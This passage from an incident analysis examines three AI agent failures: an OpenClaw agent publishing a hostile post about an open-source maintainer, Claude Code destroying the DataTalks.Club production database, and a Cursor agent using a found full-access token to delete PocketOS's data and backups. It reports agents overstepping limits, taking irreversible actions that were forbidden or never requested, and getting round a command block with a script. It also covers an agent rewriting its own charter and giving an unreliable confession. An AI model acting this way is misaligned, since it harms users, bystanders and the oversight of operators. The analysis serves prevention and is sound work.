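The operator also told the agent to set up a website, blog often about its work and "document engagement on GitHub". The operator wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages, so the agent's reports to its operator were public. When Shambaugh closed the agent's code change, that was an engagement on GitHub, so the brief, taken literally, called for some kind of post about his decision, though not a hostile one.

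When the agent did report a comment or a mention, the operator's usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me".

The agent's published account of its purpose was broader still. *About MJ Rathbun*, a page on its website, listed earning cryptocurrency to pay for further development and access to models. The operator's description of the brief does not mention money, so either the operator left this out or the agent added it.

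The rest of the charter was in a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session to tell the model what character to adopt. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default version for comparison. The study used an April release, so the default in January may have differed slightly.

| Subject | Default file | Rathbun's file |
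|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Commit to a take." |
| Conflict | No equivalent line | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| Acting in public | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No equivalent line |
| Limits | "Private things stay private." | "Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

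The line about bullying comes under the heading "Don't stand down", along with "If you're right, you're right!" These instructions could easily have led the agent to fight over a closed request. The code was right by the benchmarks, but Shambaugh had closed the request because the task was meant for human beginners, which had nothing to do with the code's speed. In the attack, the agent first insists that the code was not wrong, then looks for a discreditable reason for the refusal. Other lines could have had a similar effect. "Call things out" seems to be about warning the user of a mistake, but the agent could apply it to anyone, and it could read "Champion Free Speech" as permission to publish.

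Some of the rude wording deserves less weight. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an unrelated research project, gave its agent a file in OpenClaw's style with nearly the same lines about swearing "when it lands" and not hedging with "it depends". The lines in both files probably came from a common source, and many other agents may have been given them too. The lines about being a god and not standing down are more distinctive.

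The text under "The Only Real Rule" began with "Don't be an asshole", a rule that most people would apply to a public attack on a volunteer. Several other lines in the file pointed the other way, and nothing except the word "only" showed which should take priority. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no tricks for getting round a model's safety training and no request to harm anyone.

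### A charter that the agent could rewrite

The file ended with a line telling the agent that the file was "yours to evolve". OpenClaw's default file has the same line, so the agent could change its own charter without breaking any rule, provided it told the user. A charter that the agent can edit is a weaker barrier, because its limits depend on the behaviour of the agent they are supposed to limit. It also makes an investigation harder, since the file found afterwards may not be the one in force at the time.

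The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. Early on, they had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and what it read there may have influenced its edits. But the free speech line includes the misspelling "1st ammendment", which Shambaugh considers distinctly human. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or edited others. A dated history of the file would have resolved this, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

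Self-editing does not necessarily make an agent more aggressive. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a pilot study of simulated agents that could revise their own profiles, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. The pilot used one model and only a few runs. It also measured what the agents wrote about themselves, which may not match what they did.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) tested whether undoing such an edit is enough. It changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let the agent build up memories through repeated interactions, and then restored the original text, but the agent did not return to its original behaviour. This was a small experiment with a single model, but it suggests that if Rathbun's file had drifted, correcting it might not have corrected the agent, because any memory of "Fight back" as a lesson learned would have remained.

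### Why nothing stopped the post

The operator had told the agent to create scheduled jobs that checked for mentions, looked for projects and answered comments, and to manage those jobs itself. The agent could therefore respond to a rejection at any hour without anyone starting a session. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

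As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not reach the operator's personal data, as another OpenClaw agent did when it deleted its user's email. But this protected only the operator, because the agent could still publish to the whole internet under a name that nobody could trace.

Unlike the purchasing agent's bank token, Rathbun's access was close to what its operator intended. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to propose code, post comments and update its blog, all of which the operator wanted. An ordinary permission limit that allowed a post about a bug would also have allowed a post about a person.

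The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that might otherwise have noticed the agent move from a rejected proposal to researching a named person may have seen only part of that sequence. The switching also makes the attack harder to investigate, because the operator's statement does not identify the model that wrote it. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would have refused to write such a post if someone had asked through their websites. Without knowing which model was used, investigators cannot tell whether a safeguard failed or was absent.

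Finally, the post went online without review. The operator says they did not read it first, which is plausible because they had set up the blog to avoid being asked questions.

After the attack, the agent reported that it was getting negative feedback. The operator says their whole response was "you should act more professional". In a later comment, the agent mentioned guidance to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens on arguments. The original post stayed up after the apology, and the agent kept running for six days. The operator never explained why, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh suspects that the operator didn't end the experiment because they were too interested in how it would turn out. The operator's statement included only a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed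 you, I apologize."

If so, the fault lay in leaving the off switch to the operator, who could have used it at any time but was also the person who most wanted to see what the agent would do next. Shambaugh could not contact the operator because he did not know who they were. No AI company was running the agent, and the makers of OpenClaw had no way to shut down a copy on someone else's computer. GitHub could have suspended the account, which would have stopped the agent there but left it running. The set-up needed a way to stop the agent that did not depend on the operator's curiosity, such as a rule that paused all public activity after a complaint until someone had looked into it.

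The six days left other maintainers exposed to an agent with a known problem and apparently the same instructions, apart from a few words of advice. That period did not cause the attack, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by the agent during it.

### Whether the operator directed the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

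The technical evidence is strongest against the last of these. No one could have worked by hand at regular intervals for 59 hours. The agent also did its research and wrote several posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The posts' style was typical of a language model, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and wandered more. The statement also used curly apostrophes, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor, while the agent's posts used straight ones.

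But all of this would look much the same if the operator had sent the agent a one-line order to retaliate. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 and that someone could have been directing the agent for part of the time. On the day the story broke, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but noted scepticism about how autonomous this one was.

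The evidence on that point is weaker. The operator denies having ordered the attack, but is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their part. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The agent wrote that corrective guidance came only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The apology and the lack of further attacks make deliberate trolling less likely. However, the operator could have messaged the agent at any point, could post to the blog, and waited six days to come forward. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency in the agent's name within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks it was probably an opportunist with no connection to the operator.

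An estimate of 75% seems reasonable on this evidence, but it depends heavily on judgements about motive. The operator's messages to the agent in the hours before the post would be far better evidence, but the statement did not include them.

The operator's own account still makes them partly responsible for the attack. They had repeatedly told the agent to answer people however it wanted and not to ask first, which encouraged it to act alone even if they never encouraged an attack.

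### A narrower brief or a review before publication

The but-for test has different results for different parts of the charter. Without the instruction to blog about its work, the agent would have had much less reason to write a post, though it might have left an angry comment instead. If the charter had included that instruction but SOUL.md had not included the combative lines, the agent might have written a routine post about a closed request. A rule to accept a maintainer's decision and move on would have addressed the situation directly.

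Wilson and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the personality file matters. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. In one part of the study, they changed only SOUL.md. An agent with a contrarian personality used phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree" or "however", 32.7 times per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default agent and 7.7 for an accommodating one. Average length ranged from 9 to 261 words per post or comment.

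In another part of the study, the researchers changed the operating rules. Agents that were free to post on their own judgement had rates of 5.8 and 6.3, and agents that had to check each action first had rates of 4.8 and 7.0. Freedom to act did not by itself make the agents more argumentative. With the default personality, four other models had rates between 13.6 and 20.2, so the choice of model also mattered. Rathbun's operator kept changing the model.

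These figures support the idea that a combative file produces a combative agent, but counting "however" is a poor measure of personal attacks. Wilson and colleagues had only one agent in each condition, so they could not tell how much two identical agents would differ. They also told the agents in the personality test to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which probably strengthened the effect. A more direct test would give several models the same rejection many times, with and without the line about not standing down, and count the hostile posts.

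A small fault tree shows what each remedy could have achieved. It uses four conditions:

- A: the agent decides by itself to attack
- D: a person orders or writes the attack
- S: there is a site on which to publish it
- R: nobody other than the operator has to approve a post

The published attack is then

T = (A or D) and S and R.

A narrower charter affects only A, and so does review by the operator, because an operator who had ordered the attack would also approve it. On Shambaugh's estimates, A accounts for 75% of the probability, so even a perfect charter or a perfectly attentive operator would have had at most about a 75% chance of preventing this post. Approval by someone other than the operator removes R and works in every case. The agent had built its site itself, so taking the site away would also work only if the agent could not build another.

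A better charter would also have been an unreliable safeguard. Rathbun's file already contained a rule against behaving badly, and the default advice to ask "when in doubt" helps only if the model has doubts. The attack ended with "I know where I stand," which suggests it had none. When Wang and colleagues tested remedies on their rebuilt incidents, restating a rule left most of the harm in place, but asking the user for confirmation removed it.

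If the agent acted alone, a narrower brief would therefore probably have prevented the attack. But only a review before publication could have blocked it regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions, and only if the reviewer was willing to reject the post. This operator had set up a public blog so that the agent would send fewer messages, and might well have approved the post without reading it.

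## A task that grew: the deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform

MJ Rathbun's brief was open-ended from the start, but Alexey Grigorev's agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, began with a narrow task. On the evening of 26 February 2026, it started helping him move a small website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. About an hour later, it deleted a different site, the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community Grigorev founded that offers free courses in data and machine learning engineering. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

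Most of the evidence comes from Grigorev himself. His newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, online by 6 March, gives a timeline. A later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds details and describes some steps differently. Neither reproduces the agent's full log, so part of what follows about what information the agent had is inference.

### What the state file does

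Terraform, a HashiCorp program, builds and changes cloud infrastructure from configuration files in which an engineer lists the servers, databases and networks that should exist. It also keeps a state file, which records the real objects it manages. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and identified objects by their cloud tags, but some kinds of object cannot carry tags.

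HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* describes three main commands. `plan` compares the configuration with the objects that Terraform manages and lists the differences. `apply` makes the changes, creating missing objects and removing those that no longer belong. `destroy` deletes every managed object. It is meant mainly for temporary test systems, and HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people will not usually want to use it on long-lived objects in a live system.

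By default, Terraform stores its state file in the folder where it is run. If the file is missing, Terraform treats the infrastructure as not yet built, even though it is running in the cloud. If someone replaces the file, the next `destroy` deletes whatever the new file lists. The command does not name what it will delete, so it looks the same whichever file is in place.

### From a small website to the live platform

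Grigorev planned to move the website of AI Shipping Labs, a new community he was building, in stages. He would first copy the existing static pages to AWS, then move the domain, then test a new version of the site on a subdomain, and finally switch to it. A mistake in the first stage could have broken little more than a few pages that were still at their old host.

The task first grew when Grigorev added the new site to his existing Terraform project for the course platform, so that both could use the same private network and gateway machine. This would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site in a separate project, but he overruled it. He teaches Terraform, knew this project very well, and expected to add only five or six objects. The agent's advice was standard good practice, and there is no sign in either account that the agent had noticed a specific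 danger. Once the two sites shared a project, a mistake in the work on the new site could affect the live platform. The platform's own test and live versions already shared one state, because Grigorev worked alone and saw no reason to separate them.

He could probably have saved the money without the risk by giving the new site its own state file while still using the existing network. In 2016, the engineer Charity Majors split one large state file into several after a failure in a test environment spread to everything else. Her charity.wtf post *Terraform, VPC, and why you want a tfstate file per env* describes how a project with its own state file can still look up values in another's.

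Grigorev was also working on a new laptop. He thought the platform's state file was in AWS storage, but it was on his old computer. Keeping it there had never caused trouble, and Gruntwork, a company that sells Terraform tools and services, considers a local file fine for a personal project. The agent had a folder with configuration files but no state file, as it would for a project that had not been built yet.

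Grigorev let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. The plan listed about a hundred objects, which he realised made no sense. But he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips its permission checks, so it had started building before he could respond. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent explained that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. By then the agent had created some duplicates of the live system.

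### The clean-up

The task now included deletion. Grigorev asked the agent to examine the account with AWS's command-line tool, work out which objects were new and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production (the live system) and to show him a list first. Neither account of the incident mentions him seeing one. The instruction was explicit and the duplicates did need to be deleted, but the agent now had to tell two similar sets of objects apart, with permission to delete one of them.

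While the agent worked, Grigorev packed the Terraform folder on his old computer into an archive and copied it to the new laptop. He knew that the archive described the live platform, but he thought the clean-up was finished, so he told the agent about the archive and suggested using it to compare the old and new objects. The agent was still deleting and had now received what looked like the missing files. It unpacked them into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

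The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time. "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy," it wrote, adding that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the objects. Grigorev found this reasoning logical, and it would have been correct before the agent unpacked the archive.

| Point in the evening | What the state file listed | What `destroy` would have deleted |
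|---|---|---|
| New laptop, before the first `apply` | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped the `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live platform | The live platform |

The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the gateway machine. It would have missed any remaining duplicates, which the old state file did not list.

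Grigorev's two accounts differ on whether he gave permission. In the newsletter, the agent announces the command and he does not stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests it and he agrees. The newsletter is probably closer to the actual wording, since he wrote it within about a week and quoted the agent. In both versions, he knew about the command beforehand and accepted it, believing that it would delete only duplicates, but he had forbidden the deletion it actually caused.

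The purchasing agent's task and access grew together over months. Here the whole process took about an hour, and Grigorev mentions no change in the agent's access. Even at the start, the agent could have deleted the platform, but it had no reason to delete anything until the clean-up.

### The barriers that were missing

Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy, shows the warning "There is no undo" and waits for someone to type "yes", as a HashiCorp tutorial shows. Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation. Claude Code can also ask for permission before it acts. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some programmers let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time.

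A permission request from Claude Code would have been most useful before the first `apply`. Grigorev had already seen that a hundred objects was far too many, and a pause would have let him refuse. Without the duplicates, there would have been nothing to clean up. He would probably have approved the `destroy`, because he thought the command was a good idea. At that point, Terraform's list of resources to be deleted would have been more useful than a permission request, because it would have included the database. The agent could have produced that list without deleting anything by running `terraform plan -destroy`.

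The database itself had too little protection. AWS offers a setting that blocks deletion, which is on by default for databases created in its web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. In Terraform it is off by default, according to a copy of the documentation published by OpenFabr, and Terraform also deletes automated backups along with the database unless the user chooses otherwise. AWS had let customers keep automated backups after a deletion since 2018, when it published *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*. Grigorev was calm at first because he knew that AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. He did not know that deleting the database would delete those backups too, and he had never fully tested restoring one.

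These were latent conditions, and they were not unusual. Gruntwork, commenting on the case, notes that many small teams start with local state files, informal reviews and shared credentials, and add safeguards later. Gruntwork sells such safeguards, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

### Recovery

Around midnight, Grigorev reported the loss to AWS and paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot, or stored copy of the database, that he could not see in his own account. Restoring it required another AWS team. Meanwhile, he rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly because the Terraform files described them. The snapshot became available 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

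He could not have counted on this. AWS's documentation says that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion request, but also that customers cannot recover automated backups they chose not to keep. In the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a commenter who had worked at AWS for many years wrote that the company could almost never recover deleted customer data. Grigorev had begun planning how to reconstruct the records of the course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

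### The safeguards Grigorev added

Grigorev began adding safeguards while waiting for the snapshot. Most of them would protect equally well against a person typing the wrong command.

| Safeguard | Link it breaks |
|---|---|
| Terraform state in AWS storage | A new laptop has no record of the live system |
| A separate Terraform project for the new site | A mistake in the small job reaches the course platform |
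| No command execution or file writing by the agent; Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself | The agent builds before he has read the plan, swaps the state file or runs `destroy` |
| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | One command deletes the database |
| Extra backups outside Terraform's control, with earlier versions kept | The backups disappear with the database |
| A trial restoration every night | Nobody knows whether the backups work |

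For the trial restoration, a program creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then stops the database and keeps it until the next night's copy is ready, so Grigorev always has a recent replacement to start if the live one fails.

Moving the state file would have prevented the duplicates and so the whole chain. But Terraform would then always have the live platform's record, so a `destroy` in that project would always target the live platform. The move is therefore much safer when combined with the separate project and deletion protection. AWS's protection alone would have saved the database but not the servers around it, so the site would still have gone down. Terraform's protection rejects any plan that would delete the protected object, which would probably have stopped the entire command. Grigorev acknowledges that someone with enough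 access can switch off both.

He decided against putting the test and live systems in separate AWS accounts, which would have been a stronger barrier. An agent with credentials only for the test account could not have deleted the live database, whatever command it ran. In the interview, he recommends separate accounts for anything serious but considers them too much work for one person. He doubts that blocking individual commands is enough, and recalls a social media post about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was blocked from running a delete command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but such blocks do have this weakness, because there are many ways to delete a file.

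### Whether an unaided engineer would have done the same

Grigorev wrote in the newsletter, "This incident was my fault." He said he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, relied on backups he had not tested and made the database too easy to delete. His announcement on X, which the blog post *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes, instead began with what Claude Code had done. Nolan identifies a small set-up mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* stresses poor supervision and overly broad permissions. Each explanation includes a condition that would pass the but-for test.

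Engineers working without agents have made very similar mistakes. In February 2020, an engineer at the British Ministry of Justice was deleting old clusters of servers with `terraform destroy` and was not fully aware of which workspace, or separately stored state, he was using. According to the ministry's *Incident on 2020-02-12* (2020), he deleted the worker machines of a cluster that was still in use. Colleagues repaired it in 16 minutes by having Terraform recreate the machines. In 2019, staff at the University of Cambridge restored an old backup to a live system instead of a test one, according to the university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019).

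The software company GitLab had a worse accident in 2017. Late one evening, an engineer trying to repair a standby database deleted the files of the main one. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the regular backups had been failing and nobody knew because the mail server rejected the error messages. The company permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database.

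These cases show that a skilled person can run a destructive command on the wrong system and then find that the backups are useless. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, or whether Grigorev would have made the mistake alone, because nobody publishes reports about the times an engineer checked first and avoided it.

Grigorev says that if he had done the work himself, he would not have unpacked the live state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knew exactly what that would do. He said this in hindsight and admits he was overconfident about Terraform, but the claim is plausible. Anyone trying to spot the danger had to know that the archive described the live platform and that its state file was now in the working folder. Grigorev knew only the first, but he would have known both if he had unpacked the archive himself. He would probably also have stopped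 earlier, because Terraform would have shown him the hundred objects and waited for his "yes". But he would still have moved to the new laptop without the state file, and his database and backups would have been just as exposed to any later mistake.

The agent was better placed than Grigorev to notice the swap, because it had unpacked the archive itself. Grigorev had also told it to leave production alone. A careful engineer with that information would have previewed the deletion. Without the log, we cannot tell whether the agent missed the change in state or noticed it and misunderstood what `destroy` would do.

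Grigorev's verdict therefore explains why he missed the error better than it explains why the error could do so much damage. It also doesn't fit his first decision of the evening, when he relied on the agent too little. If he had taken its advice to create a separate project, the missing state file would not have mattered that night, because a new project would have had no existing resources to record.

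GitLab's incident review template, which appears in its *Incident review for 2022-11-30*, states that a root cause can "never be a person". This rule is useful for prevention because blaming someone does not identify what to change. Grigorev accepted the blame but also changed the system, and only one of the six safeguards in the table depends on him being more careful with the agent.

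## A forgotten credential: the deletion of the PocketOS database

Grigorev knew that his agent could reach the live course platform, but Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, did not know that his could reach the company's live database. PocketOS makes software that rental companies, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its live database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. On 24 April 2026, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a token that nobody had given it and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

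The fullest account is Crane's long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway four days after the deletion, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither includes the agent's log.

### The date, the outage and the recovery

Crane posted on Saturday 25 April and dated the deletion to Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database also dates it to 24 April. The ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which is probably a mistake.

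An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage" with significant data loss. The 30-hour figure comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had loaded a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, so the full outage was shorter. But three months of bookings and new accounts were missing for about two days. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

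Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows it dated 27 April, probably because of a time difference.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. He must have meant a later conversation, because Crane had alerted him on X within ten minutes of the deletion and was still waiting the next day.

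### From a test error to the live database

The agent was doing a routine task when a login credential did not match the one the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway stores a service's data.

The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token and the volume's ID in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. Railway deleted the volume immediately.

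It is unclear whether the agent chose the wrong volume or the test and live systems shared one. The agent later wrote that it had expected the deletion to affect only the test system, staging, and had not checked whether the volume's number was the same in both systems. Some readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, took this to mean that the systems shared a volume. Abdelwahab simply calls the deleted volume a production volume. If the systems did share it, giving each its own would have protected the live data from this mistake. Railway's records could settle the question, but neither company has published them.

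Crane also wrote on X that the agent was in Plan Mode, which Cursor advertises as read-only until the user approves a plan. If so, a product control failed as well as the model. Crane says this had happened before and quotes a Cursor employee who acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode in December 2025. One Hacker News commenter did not believe him, while others said they had seen agents in similar modes make changes anyway. Cursor's log would show which mode was active.

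### What the token allowed

A token's scope is the set of actions that it permits. A service can limit it in several ways:

- by resource, such as one project or one environment
- by operation, such as reading, changing or deleting
- by time, so that the token expires

The domain task only required adding and removing domains on PocketOS's live services. According to Abdelwahab, the token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers, so it allowed every operation on everything in the account.

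Crane exaggerated in complaining that every Railway token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. A January 2026 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and warns that a token tied to a personal account reaches "all your resources". Project keys were already available about two years earlier, when a user named pascal asked in the forum thread *API key with restricted scope?* whether a key for a single project would work with the API and learned that it would.

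Abdelwahab therefore argues that the right scope existed, although he concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. But the narrower project token could probably have deleted the production volume too, because a token for managing live domains has to work in the production environment, and Railway's documentation mentions no limit on what a project token can do there. Crane was right that PocketOS needed a token restricted by operation, which Railway did not offer.

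### Every readable credential is usable

Railway's API uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A coding agent has to read files and run commands to do its job, and it often has internet access to install software or look up documentation. With those abilities, it can use any token it finds.

Let P₀ be the set of actions that the operator meant the agent to be able to take, and let P(c) be the set that a credential c permits. If the agent can read credentials c₁ to cₙ, its effective authority is

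P₀ ∪ P(c₁) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ).

The symbol ∪ means the union of the sets, so the agent can do anything that at least one of them allows. One forgotten token with full access therefore gives the agent full access, however carefully the company restricted the others. The combined set can also grow during a run if one credential opens a store that contains more credentials.

A Hacker News commenter, sfink, described a test on a personal set-up. Claude Code was running in a fairly restrictive sandbox, and sfink asked whether it could find its own API key, the credential it used to reach Anthropic's models. The agent found the key in a couple of minutes by searching for the characters with which such keys normally begin. The key was in the agent's own settings folder, which the sandbox had to leave open for the program to work. The search also left a copy of the key in a log file.

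An engineer at PocketOS with the same files would have had the same access, but probably wouldn't have searched unrelated files for a key to fix a test login. Finding one would have taken time, and a domain token would have looked like the wrong tool. These limits had protected the company without anyone planning it. An agent can search a whole code base in seconds, and the coding agent in Anthropic's log also searched for other tokens when its first one failed.

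Telling an agent to leave credentials alone does not change what it can do. It is more reliable to run the agent where the files contain no powerful credentials, and to keep those credentials in a separate store that issues short-lived tokens for particular tasks. Blocking the agent's internet access except to approved addresses would also have stopped this request, if Railway's API was not on the list.

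### Backups that share the fate of the data

Railway's *Backups* page describes its volume backups as incremental, "copy-on-write" snapshots. Each snapshot shares all unchanged data with the volume and uses extra space only for what differs, so frequent backups take up little storage. According to a warning on the same page, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Such a copy protects against some of the failures that matter, although Crane wrote that it protects against none of them. If a faulty update corrupts a table of bookings, the company can restore the previous night's snapshot. The copy is useless only when the whole volume is lost.

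Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a volume, and a 1% chance that a backup kept elsewhere is unusable when needed. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If deleting the volume always deletes the backup, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with no backup. The long-standing 3-2-1 rule is meant to prevent this by requiring three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place.

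PocketOS's most recent copy outside the volume was three months old. Crane did not know that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on Railway's dashboard, so some of them may have survived. PocketOS could not see or restore any of these copies itself. It was lucky, as was Grigorev, whose hosting company also found a snapshot that did not appear in his account.

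### Decisions made before the agent ran

Most of the conditions existed before the agent began its task.

| Decision | Who made it, and when | Reasonable before agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes deleted through the API disappear at once | Railway, in an older part of its API | Doubtful, since its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
| No token limited to certain operations | Railway, before January 2026 | Convenient, but a known weakness |
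| Snapshots depend on the volume | Railway, in its backup design | Yes, as one of several backups |
| A full-access token stays in a project file | PocketOS, at an unknown date | Careless but common |
| No recent backup outside the volume | PocketOS, over the previous three months | No |
| The agent can read the token and send requests | PocketOS, in setting up Cursor | The question did not arise |
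| Delete a volume to fix a login problem | The agent, on 24 April | No, for an engineer in the same position |

Abdelwahab defends the API by saying that deployment scripts have always relied on it to carry out authenticated requests. A person who writes a script to delete a volume normally knows which volume it is and why it should be deleted. One Hacker News commenter who works for a service provider thought this might have made immediate deletion acceptable until agents came along. Another replied that it was never acceptable, because the big providers had added safeguards long before language models.

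The second view has better support. Engineers at GitLab and the British Ministry of Justice deleted the wrong systems with no agent involved, and Amazon already offered deletion protection and a way to keep backups after a database was deleted. Railway had also recognised the danger. In another post, Abdelwahab had described the program that delayed volume deletions, but the older API route did not use it.

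The full-access token in the file was always a risk if an intruder got in, but the chance of an accident was small while only a few trusted people could read the file. The agent made an accident more likely, even though neither the file nor the token had changed. A company that starts using agents therefore has to review old decisions that were tolerable when it made them.

### The agent's written confession

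Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied by quoting one of its rules, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed that only staging would be affected. It said it had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation and had taken a destructive step that nobody requested. It concluded that it had violated "every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Futurism pointed out that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

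When Crane asked his question, the model received the text of the session, which probably included its earlier commands and their results, and generated a plausible continuation. Models keep no private record of how they arrive at an action, so someone else with the same transcript could have written much the same answer. The question also made it clear that something had gone wrong. The rules in the transcript supplied the wording for an apology, and "I guessed instead of verifying" would fit almost any mistake.

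Experiments support this caution. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. In another Anthropic study that year, researchers planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time. Models may therefore have some access to their own workings, but too little for an investigator to rely on.

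One Hacker News commenter objected that people also invent reasons for what they do, citing Roger Sperry's experiments on patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres. This is a good reason to corroborate human confessions too, but it does not make the agent's confession stronger evidence.

Parts of the confession can be checked against the log, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The rule that the agent claimed to have broken, as quoted, forbids destructive or irreversible "git commands", which are commands to the program that stores versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule afterwards by arguing that this deletion was far worse than the examples given. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*,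 reported that the agent had ignored a ban on destructive commands. The purpose of the rule clearly covers the deletion, but an investigator who relied on the confession could miss that the rule's wording does not.

What the agent believed about the volume is much harder to check. Let E be the confession. It supports the claim that the agent guessed, as opposed to knowing that the volume was live, only to the extent that the ratio

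P(E | the agent guessed) / P(E | the agent knew)

is greater than 1. If the model would have apologised for guessing in either case, the ratio is close to 1 and the confession reveals almost nothing about which is true. Investigators could test this by giving the model transcripts in which the output plainly labelled the volume as production, and asking it to explain the deletion. If it still claimed to have guessed, they should disregard that part of its answer.

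The best evidence would be what the agent read and wrote just before the request, especially the output where it found the volume's number. If that output labelled the volume as production, the guess becomes a less convincing explanation. Reasoning written beforehand is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it can also leave out what influenced the model. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

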